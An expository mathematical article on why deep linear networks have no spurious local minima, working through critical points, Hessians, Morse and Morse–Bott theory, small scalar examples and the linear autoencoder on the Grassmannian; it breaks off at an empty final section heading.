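# The loss landscape of deep linear networks: why it has no spurious minima, and what Morse theory contributes

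## The network, its loss, and the language of Morse theory

A neural network turns an input vector into an output vector by passing it through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called weights, and then usually applies a nonlinear function, called the activation function, to every entry of the result. A deep linear network leaves out the activation function, so it computes a linear map however many layers it has, and a single matrix could compute the same map.

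Training means adjusting the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. The loss is a single number that measures the remaining mismatch, and its graph over all possible weights is called the loss landscape. Deep linear networks interest theorists because their landscape shares several features with that of ordinary deep networks. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, list a non-convex loss, more parameters than the task requires and nonlinear training dynamics, all in a model simple enough to analyse exactly. The best-known result about these networks is that every local minimum of the squared loss is global. Baldi and Hornik proved it for one hidden layer in the late 1980s, and Kawaguchi extended it to any depth in 2016.

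That result concerns individual points. *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network* (Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra, 2026) describes the global arrangement of the critical points as largely unexplored. Morse theory, a branch of topology that Marston Morse founded in the early twentieth century, seems a natural tool for studying this arrangement because it relates the points where a function's gradient is zero to the shape of the regions where the function stays below a given level. However, its theorems require conditions that the loss of a deep linear network does not meet as it stands.

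### The network and its squared loss

Suppose there are n training examples. Put the inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix X with d_0 rows, and the desired outputs as the columns of a matrix Y with d_p rows. A network of p layers has weight matrices W_1,...,W_p, where W_k has d_k rows and d_{k−1} columns. The numbers d_1,...,d_{p−1} are the widths of the hidden layers, the ones between input and output. The product of all the weights is the end-to-end matrix

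Z = W_p W_{p−1} ··· W_1,

and the network's predictions are the columns of ZX. The squared loss comes in two versions, one a function of the product and the other a function of the weights:

F(Z) = ½‖Y − ZX‖²  and  G(W_1,...,W_p) = F(W_p···W_1).

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. The training algorithm works on G. The two functions take the same value at matching arguments, but they are defined on different spaces and have very different geometry.

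F is as simple as a function of many variables can be. A function is convex if the straight segment between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph, and F is convex because it is the squared length of an expression that depends on Z linearly, up to a constant. Assume also that X has rank d_0, meaning that the inputs span the whole input space. Lejay and colleagues need no other condition on the data. Then F is strictly convex, its only minimizer is the ordinary least-squares solution Z⋆ = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹, and every other matrix costs

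F(Z) = F(Z⋆) + ½‖(Z − Z⋆)X‖².

So F is bowl-shaped. Whether the network can reach the minimum of F depends on the layer widths, because the rank of a matrix product cannot exceed the smallest dimension of any factor. A hidden layer narrower than both the input and the output is a bottleneck. If the rank of Z⋆ exceeds the bottleneck's width, the network can at best represent the matrix with the lowest loss among those whose rank is at most that width.

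G is non-convex whenever the network can do better than predicting zero for everything. The blog post *Geometry of linearized neural networks* (2016) gives a one-line proof for the function (ab − 1)². On the line a = b it becomes (a² − 1)², which is zero at a = 1 and a = −1 but 1 at a = 0. The same argument works for any network with two or more layers. Flipping the signs of W_1 and W_2 at the best weights leaves their product unchanged, and therefore the loss. At the midpoint between the two settings, W_1 and W_2 are both zero, so Z = 0 and the loss is ½‖Y‖². This is higher than the loss at both ends, which is impossible for a convex function.

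### The gradient of one layer

Almost every later argument about these networks starts from a formula for how G responds when one layer moves. Write ⟨A, B⟩ for the sum of the products of corresponding entries of two matrices. Multiplying out the square gives, for any change H in the end-to-end matrix,

F(Z + H) = F(Z) + ⟨∇F(Z), H⟩ + ½‖HX‖²,  with ∇F(Z) = (ZX − Y)Xᵀ.

Now replace W_k by W_k + V and leave the other layers alone. Let A = W_p···W_{k+1} be the product of the layers after it and B = W_{k−1}···W_1 the product of the layers before it, with the convention that an empty product is the identity matrix. The end-to-end matrix changes from Z to Z + AVB. Putting H = AVB into the expansion, the first-order term is ⟨∇F(Z), AVB⟩, and moving A and B to the other side of the inner product turns it into ⟨Aᵀ∇F(Z)Bᵀ, V⟩. The matrix paired with V is by definition the gradient, so

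∇G with respect to W_k = (W_p···W_{k+1})ᵀ ∇F(Z) (W_{k−1}···W_1)ᵀ.

With the other layers held fixed, the second-order term is ½‖AVBX‖², which is never negative, so G is a convex quadratic function of any single layer. Its non-convexity arises only when several layers vary together.

The formula also shows how the gradient can vanish. Either ∇F(Z) = 0, in which case Z = Z⋆ and the network is at the minimum of F, or ∇F(Z) is not zero but its product with the matrices on either side is. For example, if a network of two or more layers has all its weights at zero, every layer's gradient is zero no matter how bad the predictions are. Z⋆ is the only flat point of F, so every other flat point of G comes from writing Z as a product. If the network has a bottleneck, these other points can include the global minimum of G.

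### Critical points and curvature

A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero, which here means that the formula above gives zero for all p layers. A critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum is called a saddle point. A local minimum is spurious if its value is above the global minimum. For example, the function 3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x² has derivative 12x(x + 1)(x − 2). It has a spurious local minimum at x = −1 with value −5, a local maximum at x = 0 with value 0, and its global minimum at x = 2 with value −32. A descent method that starts left of zero and takes small steps converges to x = −1 instead of the global minimum.

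The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is used to tell the kinds of critical point apart. Its eigenvalues measure curvature along perpendicular directions and are positive where the function bends up and negative where it bends down. A critical point is nondegenerate if no eigenvalue is zero, and its index is the number of negative eigenvalues. A saddle point is a strict saddle if it has at least one negative eigenvalue and a non-strict saddle if it has none. A non-strict saddle still has a way down, but it can't be found from second derivatives alone.

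| Function | Hessian eigenvalues at the origin | Type of critical point |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 2, 2 | nondegenerate minimum, index 0 |
| x² − y² | 2, −2 | nondegenerate strict saddle, index 1 |
| x² − y², as a function of x, y and z | 2, −2, 0 | degenerate strict saddle |
| x² − y⁴ | 2, 0 | non-strict saddle |
| x⁴ | 0 | degenerate minimum |

The last two rows show the limits of the Hessian. Moving from the origin along y lowers x² − y⁴, but only at fourth order. Wendin and Altafini make the same point about minima with x⁴/4, whose second derivative is zero at its global minimum. The difference between strict and non-strict saddles also matters in training. Gradient methods almost surely avoid strict saddles, whereas non-strict ones are often associated with plateaus, where training can slow so much that it stops too early.

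For a deep linear network the Hessian has a useful explicit form. Move all the layers at once, from W_k to W_k + tV_k. Let R_1 be the sum of all the products obtained from W_p···W_1 by swapping one W_k for its V_k, and R_2 the sum of those with two swaps. Then Z changes by tR_1 + t²R_2 plus higher powers of t. Substituting this into the expansion of F and collecting the terms in t² gives the curvature of G in the direction (V_1,...,V_p):

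‖R_1X‖² + 2⟨∇F(Z), R_2⟩.

Since ‖R_1X‖² is never negative, any downward curvature has to come from the other term, and that term needs a nonzero ∇F(Z).

### How critical points shape the regions below a level

The sublevel region of a function f at level c is the set of points where f is at most c. If f is the height of a terrain and water rises through the ground to height c everywhere, the sublevel region is the part under water. Morse theory tracks how the shape of this region changes as c increases. The theory applies to Morse functions, which are smooth functions whose critical points are all nondegenerate.

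Its local ingredient is the Morse lemma. Around a nondegenerate critical point P of index k, one can choose coordinates, possibly curved ones, in which f is exactly

f(P) − x_1² − ... − x_k² + x_{k+1}² + ... + x_m².

This expression has no higher-order terms, so the index determines the behaviour of f near P, up to a smooth change of coordinates. The gradient of the expression is zero only at the origin. *How Regularization Affects the Geometry of Loss Functions* (Bottman, Cooper and Lerario, 2023) points out that nondegenerate critical points are therefore isolated, meaning that each has a neighbourhood containing no other critical point.

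Nondegenerate critical points also survive small perturbations. Adding a small smooth function to f shifts such a point slightly but doesn't remove or split it, because the Hessian is invertible and the equation "gradient equals zero" still has exactly one solution nearby. The eigenvalues move a little without crossing zero, so the index stays the same. The University of Toronto course notes *1341HS Morse Theory* contain a global version of this result. On a compact space (closed and bounded, for a subset of ordinary space), any function whose values and first two derivatives are close enough to those of a Morse function is also Morse. Degenerate critical points can disappear or split under small perturbations. For example, x³ has one critical point, but for small positive ε, x³ + εx has none and x³ − εx has two.

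The shape of the sublevel region does not change between critical values, the levels at which critical points occur. More precisely, if the band where a ≤ f ≤ b is compact and contains no critical point, then a smooth deformation carries the sublevel region at level b onto the one at level a. To prove this, we move each point in the band against the gradient, at a speed that makes f fall by one unit per unit of time. This is possible because the gradient is never zero there. After time b − a, the region at level b has moved exactly onto the region at level a.

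At a critical value the shape does change, and Nicolaescu, in *An Invitation to Morse Theory*, calls the theorem describing the change the fundamental structural theorem. Suppose all sublevel regions are compact and exactly one critical point, of index k, lies at level c. Then the region just above c is the region just below c with a k-handle attached. In m dimensions a k-handle is a k-dimensional disc thickened in the remaining m − k directions, and it joins the old region along the thickened rim of the disc. The function x² − y² gives the picture for k = 1. Just below level zero its sublevel region consists of two separate pieces, one above the x-axis and one below it. Just above level zero a bridge through the origin connects them. (These particular regions are unbounded, but near the origin the picture is the same as in the theorem.)

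Akhtiamov and Thomson (2022), in *Connectedness of loss landscapes via the lens of Morse theory*, work out how attaching a handle changes the number of connected components. A 0-dimensional disc is a point, and its rim is empty, so a 0-handle attaches to nothing and forms a new component. A 1-dimensional disc is a line segment, and its rim is its two endpoints, so a 1-handle attaches at two ends. It merges two components if the ends land on different ones, and makes a loop if both land on the same one. From k = 2 upward the rim is connected (a circle, a sphere and so on), so the whole handle attaches to one component. Therefore only a critical point of index 0 can create a new component, and only one of index 1 can merge two.

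In the one-variable example above, 3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x², the sublevel region is empty below level −32. At −32 an interval appears around x = 2, and at −5 a second one appears around x = −1. At level 0 the two intervals meet at the local maximum, which in one dimension has index 1, and above that level there is a single interval.

If a loss function satisfied the hypotheses and had a spurious minimum, its sublevel set would be disconnected at levels just above that minimum's value, because the piece around the spurious minimum would not yet touch the piece around the global minimum. Two separate minima would also force a saddle between them. Each path from one minimum to the other has a highest point, and the saddle's level would be the lowest of these heights. Nicolaescu presents a version of this argument as the mountain-pass lemma.

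Morse theory also puts a constraint on the total number of critical points. The Euler characteristic of a shape built from cells is the number of even-dimensional cells minus the number of odd-dimensional ones. It equals 1 for a ball, 0 for a circle and 2 for the surface of a sphere, and it does not depend on how one builds the shape. Each critical point of index k contributes one k-dimensional cell. If m_k is the number of critical points of index k, then for a Morse function on a compact space without boundary

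m_0 − m_1 + m_2 − m_3 + ... = Euler characteristic of the space.

Nicolaescu's example is a lumpy sphere whose height function has one minimum, one saddle and two maxima, so the count is 1 − 1 + 2 = 2. The space of all weights is not compact, but the count still holds there for a Morse function with compact sublevel regions and finitely many critical points. The right-hand side is then 1, because ordinary space of any dimension can shrink to a point. The one-variable example has two minima and one point of index 1, and 2 − 1 = 1. It follows that such a function has an odd number of critical points.

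### Where the deep linear loss breaks the hypotheses

These global theorems require the sublevel regions to be bounded and all critical points to be nondegenerate. The sublevel regions are automatically closed, so in the space of weights they are compact exactly when they are bounded.

The theorems are false without boundedness. The function eˣ has no critical points, yet its sublevel region is empty at level 0 and a half-line at every positive level. The shape changes without a critical point because eˣ approaches 0 only as x goes to minus infinity. The University of Toronto notes give an even simpler counterexample, made by deleting a single point from the band between two levels.

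The loss of a deep linear network fails both conditions because its layers can be rescaled without changing the loss. Multiplying W_1 by a positive number t and dividing W_2 by t preserves the end-to-end matrix, and therefore the loss, but the weights grow without bound as t grows (or as t shrinks to zero, if W_1 is zero and W_2 is not). Sublevel regions are therefore unbounded. The same rescaling divides the gradient with respect to W_1 by t, multiplies the gradient with respect to W_2 by t, and leaves the other gradients unchanged. A critical point thus stays critical all along the curve, so it is not isolated and, by the Morse lemma, is degenerate. The argument works for any pair of neighbouring layers, so it applies to every critical point at which some weight is nonzero.

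Wendin and Altafini describe the full symmetry. At each hidden layer, one can multiply the incoming weights on the left by any invertible matrix P and the outgoing weights on the right by P⁻¹, which changes the basis of the hidden units. For example, with two square layers of size d and an invertible Z⋆, the minimizers are exactly the pairs W_1 = P, W_2 = Z⋆P⁻¹, a family of dimension d². Wendin and Altafini also state that no critical point is isolated, which is slightly too strong. The symmetry fixes the point where all weights are zero, and for the two-weight loss ½(1 − vw)² the Hessian there has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the point is nondegenerate and isolated.

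Akhtiamov and Thomson name the same two obstacles for neural networks in general and propose to remove both by adding a small multiple λ of the sum of squared weights to the loss. Sublevel sets are then bounded, because wherever the penalized loss is at most c, the sum of squared weights is at most c/λ. For nondegeneracy, they argue that the penalty shifts every Hessian eigenvalue by the same constant, so a well-chosen λ makes them all nonzero. They concede that this reasoning is loose, and it does have a gap, because the penalty also moves the critical points, and the eigenvalues at the old critical points do not show whether the new ones are nondegenerate.

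The other option is to keep the loss and relax the theory. A Morse–Bott function may have smooth manifolds of critical points, such as curves or surfaces, provided that the null space of the Hessian at each critical point consists of exactly the directions tangent to the manifold. For example, the minima of (x² + y² − 1)² form the unit circle, and the curvature is zero along the circle but positive across it. Most of Morse theory carries over when sublevel regions are bounded. Passing a critical manifold of index k attaches a k-dimensional disc at every point of the manifold. In the Euler characteristic count, the manifold contributes its own Euler characteristic, with a minus sign if k is odd. In the example, the circle contributes 0 and the local maximum at the origin contributes 1, which adds up to 1, the Euler characteristic of the plane.

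Families of critical points that arise from a symmetry, like those of the deep linear loss, are the usual setting for Morse–Bott functions. But the loss of a two-weight network whose target is zero, which is x²y² up to a factor of ½, is not Morse–Bott. Its critical points fill both coordinate axes, and they do not form a smooth manifold at the origin, where the axes cross. For networks with activation functions, Bottman and colleagues cite earlier work in which Cooper found sets of critical points on which the loss is not Morse–Bott.

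## One unit per layer: landscapes that can be worked out by hand

The smallest deep linear network has one input, one hidden unit and one output. Its two weight matrices are plain numbers v and w, and its end-to-end matrix is the product vw. With a single training example whose input and target are both 1, the loss is

G(v, w) = ½(1 − vw)².

Lejay and colleagues use this function as the starting example for their study of the whole landscape. For any data with one input and one output, the loss is a constant plus ½‖X‖²(Z⋆ − vw)². If Z⋆ is not zero, dividing v by Z⋆ turns this into a constant plus a positive multiple of ½(1 − vw)². Rescaling an axis changes neither the signs of the Hessian eigenvalues at a critical point nor the way the sublevel regions fit together, so the results below hold for all one-input, one-output data with nonzero Z⋆.

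### Two weights: a saddle between two curves of minima

The partial derivatives of G are −(1 − vw)w and −(1 − vw)v. Both are zero exactly when vw = 1 or v = w = 0. The critical points are therefore the hyperbola vw = 1, where the loss is 0, and the origin, where it is ½.

To find the curvature, move from (v, w) to (v + ta, w + tb). The product changes by t(aw + bv) + t²ab, and the general curvature formula for deep linear networks becomes

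(aw + bv)² − 2(1 − vw)ab.

The only quadratic term of the loss at the origin is −2ab, so the Hessian there has eigenvalue −2 in the direction (1, 1) and +2 in the direction (1, −1). The origin is therefore a nondegenerate saddle of index 1. The loss falls if the two weights move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they do so with opposite signs.

On the hyperbola, only the other term, (aw + bv)², remains. It is zero in the direction (v, −w), which is tangent to the hyperbola. In the perpendicular direction (w, v), the eigenvalue is v² + w², which is positive. The zero eigenvalue at each minimum means that G is not a Morse function, but G is Morse–Bott because the curvature vanishes only in the direction tangent to the curve of minima.

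Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) worked out the same scalar case in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, and it led them to conjecture their results for larger two-layer networks. They also found that a small penalty on the squared weights replaces the hyperbola of minima with two isolated minima.

The positive eigenvalue varies widely along the hyperbola. It is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), although the network computes the same map at both points. One therefore can't judge the learned map by how sharply the loss curves around a minimum. Lejay and colleagues credit Dinh and colleagues with the general objection that rescaling the weights can make a sharp minimum arbitrarily flat without changing any prediction.

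### The region below each level

The loss is at most c exactly when

1 − √(2c) ≤ vw ≤ 1 + √(2c).

The sublevel region is the union of the hyperbolas vw = z for z in an interval centred on 1. Its topology depends on whether that interval contains zero.

At c = 0 the region is the hyperbola vw = 1, which has one branch where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. For c between 0 and ½, each branch thickens into a band. The bands stay in their own quadrants because any path between them must cross vw = 0, where the loss is ½.

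At c = ½ the interval reaches zero, and the region includes both coordinate axes. The axes cross at the origin, where the two bands touch. Just above ½, a bridge through the origin connects the bands, as a 1-handle does. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, use this pair of axes as their simplest example of how the set of weights with product zero can split into several algebraic pieces.

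Each band can shrink to a point, so the two bands together have Euler characteristic 2. The 1-handle subtracts 1, which gives 2 − 1 = 1, the Euler characteristic of the plane. A scaling argument confirms this without Morse theory. For c ≥ ½, the interval contains zero, so vw stays inside it when both weights are multiplied by a number t between 0 and 1, which multiplies vw by t². The whole region therefore shrinks to the origin as t goes from 1 to 0, so its Euler characteristic is 1.

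Morse theory gives the right answer here even though the bands are unbounded, which violates a hypothesis of its theorems. On an unbounded region, the downhill deformation behind those theorems can fail only if the gradient fades away far out, because points may then run off to infinity. From the partial derivatives,

‖∇G‖² = (1 − vw)²(v² + w²) = 2G(v² + w²).

At any loss level above zero, the gradient gets longer as the weights grow and can approach zero only near the origin, so no point escapes to infinity.

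### Disconnected, but without spurious minima

The sublevel region can have separate pieces even when the loss has no spurious minima, although a spurious minimum would normally show up as a separate piece. For the two-weight loss, the sublevel region below level ½ has two pieces, and each contains an entire branch of global minima.

The Euler characteristic can't rule out spurious minima either. The polynomial 3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x² has one and still gives the same 2 − 1 = 1, because the count doesn't depend on the heights of the minima.

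A better test is whether every connected component of a sublevel region contains a global minimum. Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018), in *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*, call a component without one a spurious valley. A loss has no spurious valleys exactly when every starting point has a path to a global minimum along which the loss never rises.

*Spurious Valleys, NP-hardness, and Tractability of Sparse Matrix Factorization With Fixed Support* (2021) points out that spurious valleys and spurious minima are related but not the same. The function x²e⁻ˣ has only one local minimum, with value zero at x = 0. But it also falls towards zero as x goes to infinity, so at low levels its sublevel region includes a spurious valley, a half-line that contains no minimum. Conversely, a slope with a level shelf partway down has spurious minima but no spurious valley.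 Points inside the shelf are local minima because nothing nearby is lower, but one can walk along the shelf and continue down.

To exclude spurious minima of the shelf kind as well, Venturi and colleagues ask for a path along which the loss strictly falls. For the two-weight loss such paths are easy to write down:

- If w is not zero, hold it fixed and move v in a straight line to 1/w. The loss is a convex quadratic in v, so it falls all the way to zero.
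- If w is zero but v is not, hold v fixed and move w to 1/v.
- From the origin, move along the diagonal to (1, 1).

Every point that is not a global minimum therefore has lower points arbitrarily close to it, so G has no spurious minima. This proves the two-weight case without using handles or indices.

### Three weights: the Hessian vanishes at the origin

Adding one more layer with a single unit gives

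G(u, v, w) = ½(1 − uvw)².

The partial derivatives are −(1 − uvw) times vw, uw and uv. Away from the surface uvw = 1, all three vanish exactly when at least two of the weights are zero. The critical set therefore consists of that surface, which is the set of global minima, and the three coordinate axes, where the loss is ½.

| Critical points | Loss | Hessian eigenvalues | Directions of zero curvature |
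|---|---|---|---|
| The surface uvw = 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1/u² + 1/v² + 1/w² | tangent to the surface |
| (a, 0, 0) with a ≠ 0, and likewise on the other axes | ½ | 0, a, −a | along the axis |
| The origin | ½ | 0, 0, 0 | all |

The middle row is the two-weight example again, with u fixed at a. The loss is then ½(1 − avw)², which has a saddle of index 1 at v = w = 0. The curvature at this saddle shrinks as a approaches 0 and is zero at the origin.

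The origin is still a saddle. Along the line (t, t, t) the loss is ½(1 − t³)², which is roughly ½ − t³ for small t, so it falls for positive t and rises for negative t. But the change is only of third order, so the origin is a non-strict saddle. *Learning deep linear neural networks* (2019) proves more generally that the all-zero point is never a strict saddle in a network with three or more layers. Training that starts near the origin therefore begins on a flatter plateau than in the two-weight case.

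The saddle can also be recognised without any expansion. In *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (2019), Trager, Kohn and Bruna prove that a critical point is a saddle if, arbitrarily close to it, other weights compute the same end-to-end matrix without being critical. If the point were a local minimum, nearby weights with the same loss would also be local minima, and hence critical. The same argument rules out a local maximum. At the origin, the nearby point (ε, ε, 0) also has product zero, but the derivative with respect to w there is −ε², so it is not critical. The test also works for the other points on the axes.

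The three-weight loss is not Morse–Bott because the condition fails at the origin, where the three axes of critical points meet. Removing a point from a smooth curve leaves two pieces near that point, but removing the origin from the three axes leaves six, so the critical set is not a smooth curve there. The condition holds at every other critical point, since the table lists zero curvature only in directions tangent to the critical set.

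### Four pieces that meet at one level

As before, G ≤ c means that the product lies between 1 − √(2c) and 1 + √(2c). For c below ½ the product must be positive, so either all three weights are positive or exactly one is. The set where G ≤ c therefore has four separate pieces, each in a different octant and each containing one sheet of the surface uvw = 1.

Trager and colleagues prove the general theorem behind this count. Let r be the largest rank that the layer widths allow. If a matrix Z has rank r, the weight settings with product Z form 2ᵇ path-connected components, where b is the number of hidden layers of width exactly r. If Z has lower rank, they form a single component. With one unit in each of p layers, a nonzero product gives 2ᵖ⁻¹ components and a zero product gives one.

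In *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) show that the global minima also form 2ᵖ⁻¹ connected components for p square layers of any common width, provided that X and Y are invertible. Their argument uses the sign of each weight matrix's determinant in place of the sign of each weight, since the determinant cannot change sign along a path of invertible matrices.

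At c = ½ all four pieces of the three-weight region meet. Any two of them touch along exactly one half-axis. For example, the octant where all weights are positive and the octant where only u is positive touch along the positive u-axis. The six pairs of pieces match the six half-axes one to one, so the pieces and half-axes are arranged like the corners and edges of a tetrahedron.

The Morse–Bott rule gives the wrong Euler characteristic if we ignore the origin. Each half-axis consists of saddles of index 1 and adds a bridge between two pieces. Six bridges between four pieces give an Euler characteristic of 4 − 6 = −2, which corresponds to a connected shape with three independent loops. But multiplying all weights by t shrinks the true region to the origin, as in the two-weight case, so it has no loops and its Euler characteristic is 1. The difference of 3 has to come from the origin, where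 the bridges meet and the loops close up.

A single handle cannot join the four pieces. Joining them takes at least three 1-handles, and three give the correct count, 4 − 3 = 1. But the loss does not have three separate saddle points that could correspond to these handles. The Hessian at the origin is zero, so we cannot use its index to predict the change.

None of this creates a spurious minimum. If at least two weights are nonzero, holding them fixed and moving the third until the product is 1 steadily lowers the loss to its minimum. From a point (a, 0, 0), the loss falls if v and w move away from zero together, with the same sign when a is positive and opposite signs when a is negative. From the origin, the loss falls along the diagonal to (1, 1, 1).

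Adding a skip connection removes the bad point. Zhao and colleagues feed the network's input directly into the last layer, along with the output of the second. In the scalar case the end-to-end map becomes w(uv + 1), and they show that the set of global minima has three components instead of four. There are three because each pair (u, v) with uv ≠ −1 gives exactly one minimum, at w = 1/(uv + 1), and the two branches of the curve uv = −1 divide the (u, v) plane into three parts.

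The remaining critical points have w = 0 and uv = −1. They form two smooth curves at level ½, where the Hessian eigenvalues are 0 and ±√(u² + v²). The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction tangent to the curve, so this loss is Morse–Bott. The three pieces of minima and two curves of index-1 saddles give 3 − 2 = 1, which is the Euler characteristic of the parameter space without any contribution from a degenerate point.

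## Two layers and the linear autoencoder: a case where the loss becomes a true Morse function

When every layer has one unit, a critical point either fits the data as well as possible or the product of its weights is zero. A hidden layer with k units allows intermediate critical points, where the network reproduces some directions of the data and ignores others. In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, Baldi and Hornik (1989) classified all critical points for networks with one hidden layer. Simulations had led several researchers to believe that bad local minima were not a serious problem for gradient training, but no mathematical result supported this belief at the time.

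### Critical points as choices of principal directions

Take a network with m inputs, m outputs and k hidden units, where k is at most m. Assume that XXᵀ is invertible, so that the least-squares solution Z⋆ is unique. The matrix

Σ = Z⋆XXᵀZ⋆ᵀ

describes how the best linear predictions Z⋆X vary. For a unit vector u, uᵀΣu is the sum of the squared components of these predictions along u. The eigenvectors u_1,...,u_m of Σ are the principal directions of the predictions, in decreasing order of their eigenvalues λ_1,...,λ_m. Baldi and Hornik assume that the eigenvalues are positive and all different.

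Suppose first that the columns of W_2 are linearly independent. Setting the gradient with respect to W_1 to zero gives W_1 = (W_2ᵀW_2)⁻¹W_2ᵀZ⋆, and therefore

Z = PZ⋆,

where P is the orthogonal projection onto the k-dimensional plane that the columns of W_2 span. The loss at such a point is ½(‖Y‖² − tr(PΣ)), where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries.

The gradient with respect to W_2 must also vanish. Multiplying this condition on the right by W_2ᵀ gives PΣP = ΣP. The left side is symmetric, so ΣP is too, which means P commutes with Σ. Because the eigenvalues of Σ are distinct, P must be diagonal in the basis u_1,...,u_m. Its diagonal entries are 0 or 1 because it is a projection, so P projects onto the span of k of the principal directions.

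Up to the choice of factorization, there are therefore (m choose k) critical points of rank k, one for each set I of k indices. The loss at the critical point for I is ½‖Y‖² minus half the sum of the eigenvalues indexed by I. This loss is lowest when I = {1,...,k}.

The best-known special case is the linear autoencoder, whose targets are its own inputs. The hidden layer compresses each input from m numbers to k, and the output layer maps those k numbers back to an approximation of the input. Here Y = X, Z⋆ is the identity and Σ = XXᵀ, so the eigenvalues of Σ are the squared singular values of X. The best network projects the data onto their top k principal directions, as principal component analysis does.

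To show that no other choice is a local minimum, Baldi and Hornik tilt the plane. Suppose I contains j but omits some r with λ_r > λ_j. Replace u_j by (u_j + εu_r)/√(1 + ε²) and adjust W_1 to fit the new plane. Then tr(PΣ) grows by

ε²(λ_r − λ_j)/(1 + ε²),

and the loss falls by half of that, however small ε is. The point is not a local maximum either, because with W_2 fixed the loss is strictly convex in W_1. It is therefore a saddle.

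If the columns of W_2 are dependent, some combination of the hidden units has no effect on the output. A small change to the weights leading into this combination can make the rows of W_1 independent without changing the loss. The loss is then strictly convex in W_2, and its unique minimizer has rank k. The current W_2 has lower rank, so moving it towards the minimizer lowers the loss, which means these points are saddles too.

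### Every saddle is strict

Baldi and Hornik's argument shows that there are lower points nearby, but not that the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. Zhu, Soudry and colleagues (2018) proved in *The Global Optimization Geometry of Shallow Linear Neural Networks* that if XXᵀ is invertible, every critical point that is not a global minimum is a strict saddle, meaning that the Hessian there does have a negative eigenvalue. This holds for any layer widths and any targets.

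Dropping the conditions on the targets matters because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, full rank fails in a natural case. If a network with a narrow hidden layer generated the targets, Σ has rank at most k, so some of its eigenvalues are zero. Baldi and Hornik considered their assumptions mild because random matrices satisfy them with probability one.

Vidal, Zhu and Haeffele, in *Optimization Landscape of Neural Networks*, give explicit directions of negative curvature. Recall that the curvature of the loss is ‖R_1X‖² + 2⟨∇F(Z), R_2⟩, where R_1 collects the first-order changes in the product and R_2 the second-order ones. There are two cases:

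- If the columns of W_2 are independent, use the tilt from u_j towards u_r. The first term is λ_j + λ_r and the second is −2λ_r, so the curvature is λ_j − λ_r, which is negative.
- If W_2a = 0 for some nonzero vector a, add tbaᵀ to W_2 and tαacᵀ to W_1, where b and c are vectors and α is a number. The first term does not depend on α, while the second is 2α‖a‖²bᵀ∇F(Z)c. Unless ∇F(Z) = 0, one can choose b and c so that bᵀ∇F(Z)c is not zero, and then a suitable α makes the total negative.

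These two directions are enough to prove the theorem of Zhu and colleagues. The proof also covers repeated or zero eigenvalues, because any plane whose projection commutes with Σ still has a basis of eigenvectors. If no tilt gives negative curvature, the plane keeps the k largest eigenvalues and the point is a global minimum. Zhu and colleagues' own proof is longer. They first added a penalty that keeps the two layers balanced, proved the result for the penalized loss, and then transferred it to the original loss.

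Vidal and colleagues also cite a 2018 result of Nouiehed and Razaviyayn that the two-layer loss has no spurious minima even when XXᵀ is not invertible. This result requires the two layers to vary independently. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) studies autoencoders with tied weights, where W_2 is always the transpose of W_1, and finds spurious local minima when the data do not span the input space.

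A small example shows how they arise. Take one hidden unit, a single data point (1, 0) and tied weights (a, b). The squared error is

(1 − a²)² + a²b² = 1 + a²(a² + b² − 2).

The error is zero at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). At (0, b) with b² > 2 the error is 1, and no nearby point has a lower error because a² + b² − 2 stays positive. If the input and output weights can differ, the error can decrease from the same point. Changing the input weights from (0, b) to (δ, b) and the output weights from (0, b) to (b²δ, b) gives an error of 1 − b²δ² + b⁴δ⁴, which is below 1 for small nonzero δ.

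### The loss as a function on planes

At a critical point where W_2 has independent columns, the loss depends only on the plane that these columns span. Kunin and colleagues use this to replace the autoencoder's weights by the plane itself. For a k-dimensional plane S through the origin, let D(S) be the sum of the squared distances from the data points to S. If P is the projection onto S, then

D(S) = ‖X − PX‖² = ‖X‖² − tr(PXXᵀ).

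This is twice the lowest training loss that the network can reach when the columns of W_2 span S.

The Grassmannian is the set of all k-dimensional planes through the origin in m-dimensional space. It is a smooth space of dimension k(m − k). For example, the lines through the origin in the ordinary plane form a circle, because an angle describes each line and a half turn gives the same line again. The Grassmannian is compact and has no boundary, and it contains each plane only once, however many weight matrices span it. This removes both obstacles to Morse theory, unbounded regions and families of equivalent factorizations.

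Kunin and colleagues prove that if the singular values of X are positive and all different, D is a Morse function with exactly (m choose k) critical points. These are the planes through k principal directions of the data. The index of the plane with directions i_1 < ... < i_k is

(i_1 − 1) + (i_2 − 2) + ... + (i_k − k).

To derive the formula, start from the plane S_I that keeps the directions in I, and tilt it slightly. The new plane contains, for each kept direction i, the vector u_i plus a small combination of the omitted directions, with coefficient a_ri on u_r. These k(m − k) coefficients are coordinates for the planes near S_I. Expanding the trace to second order gives

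D = D(S_I) + sum over all i in I and r not in I of (λ_i − λ_r)a_ri² + higher-order terms.

Each coordinate rotates one kept direction towards one omitted direction. The rotation lowers the loss if the omitted direction has the larger eigenvalue, that is, if r < i. The eigenvalues are all different, so no coefficient is zero and the critical point is nondegenerate.

The index is therefore the number of pairs in which an omitted direction comes before a kept one. Of the i_j − 1 directions before i_j, the plane keeps j − 1 and omits the other i_j − j, each of which gives one downhill rotation. Summing i_j − j over all kept directions gives the formula.

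Topologists already knew this function. *Morse theory in the 1990's* uses the trace of a projection times a diagonal matrix as a main example on complex Grassmannians. Duan's *Morse functions and cohomology of homogeneous spaces* finds the same eigenvalue differences in the Hessian there, with an index twice as large because each complex rotation has two real dimensions. The calculation also covers two-layer networks with other targets if we replace XXᵀ with Σ.

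### Two hidden units and four-dimensional data

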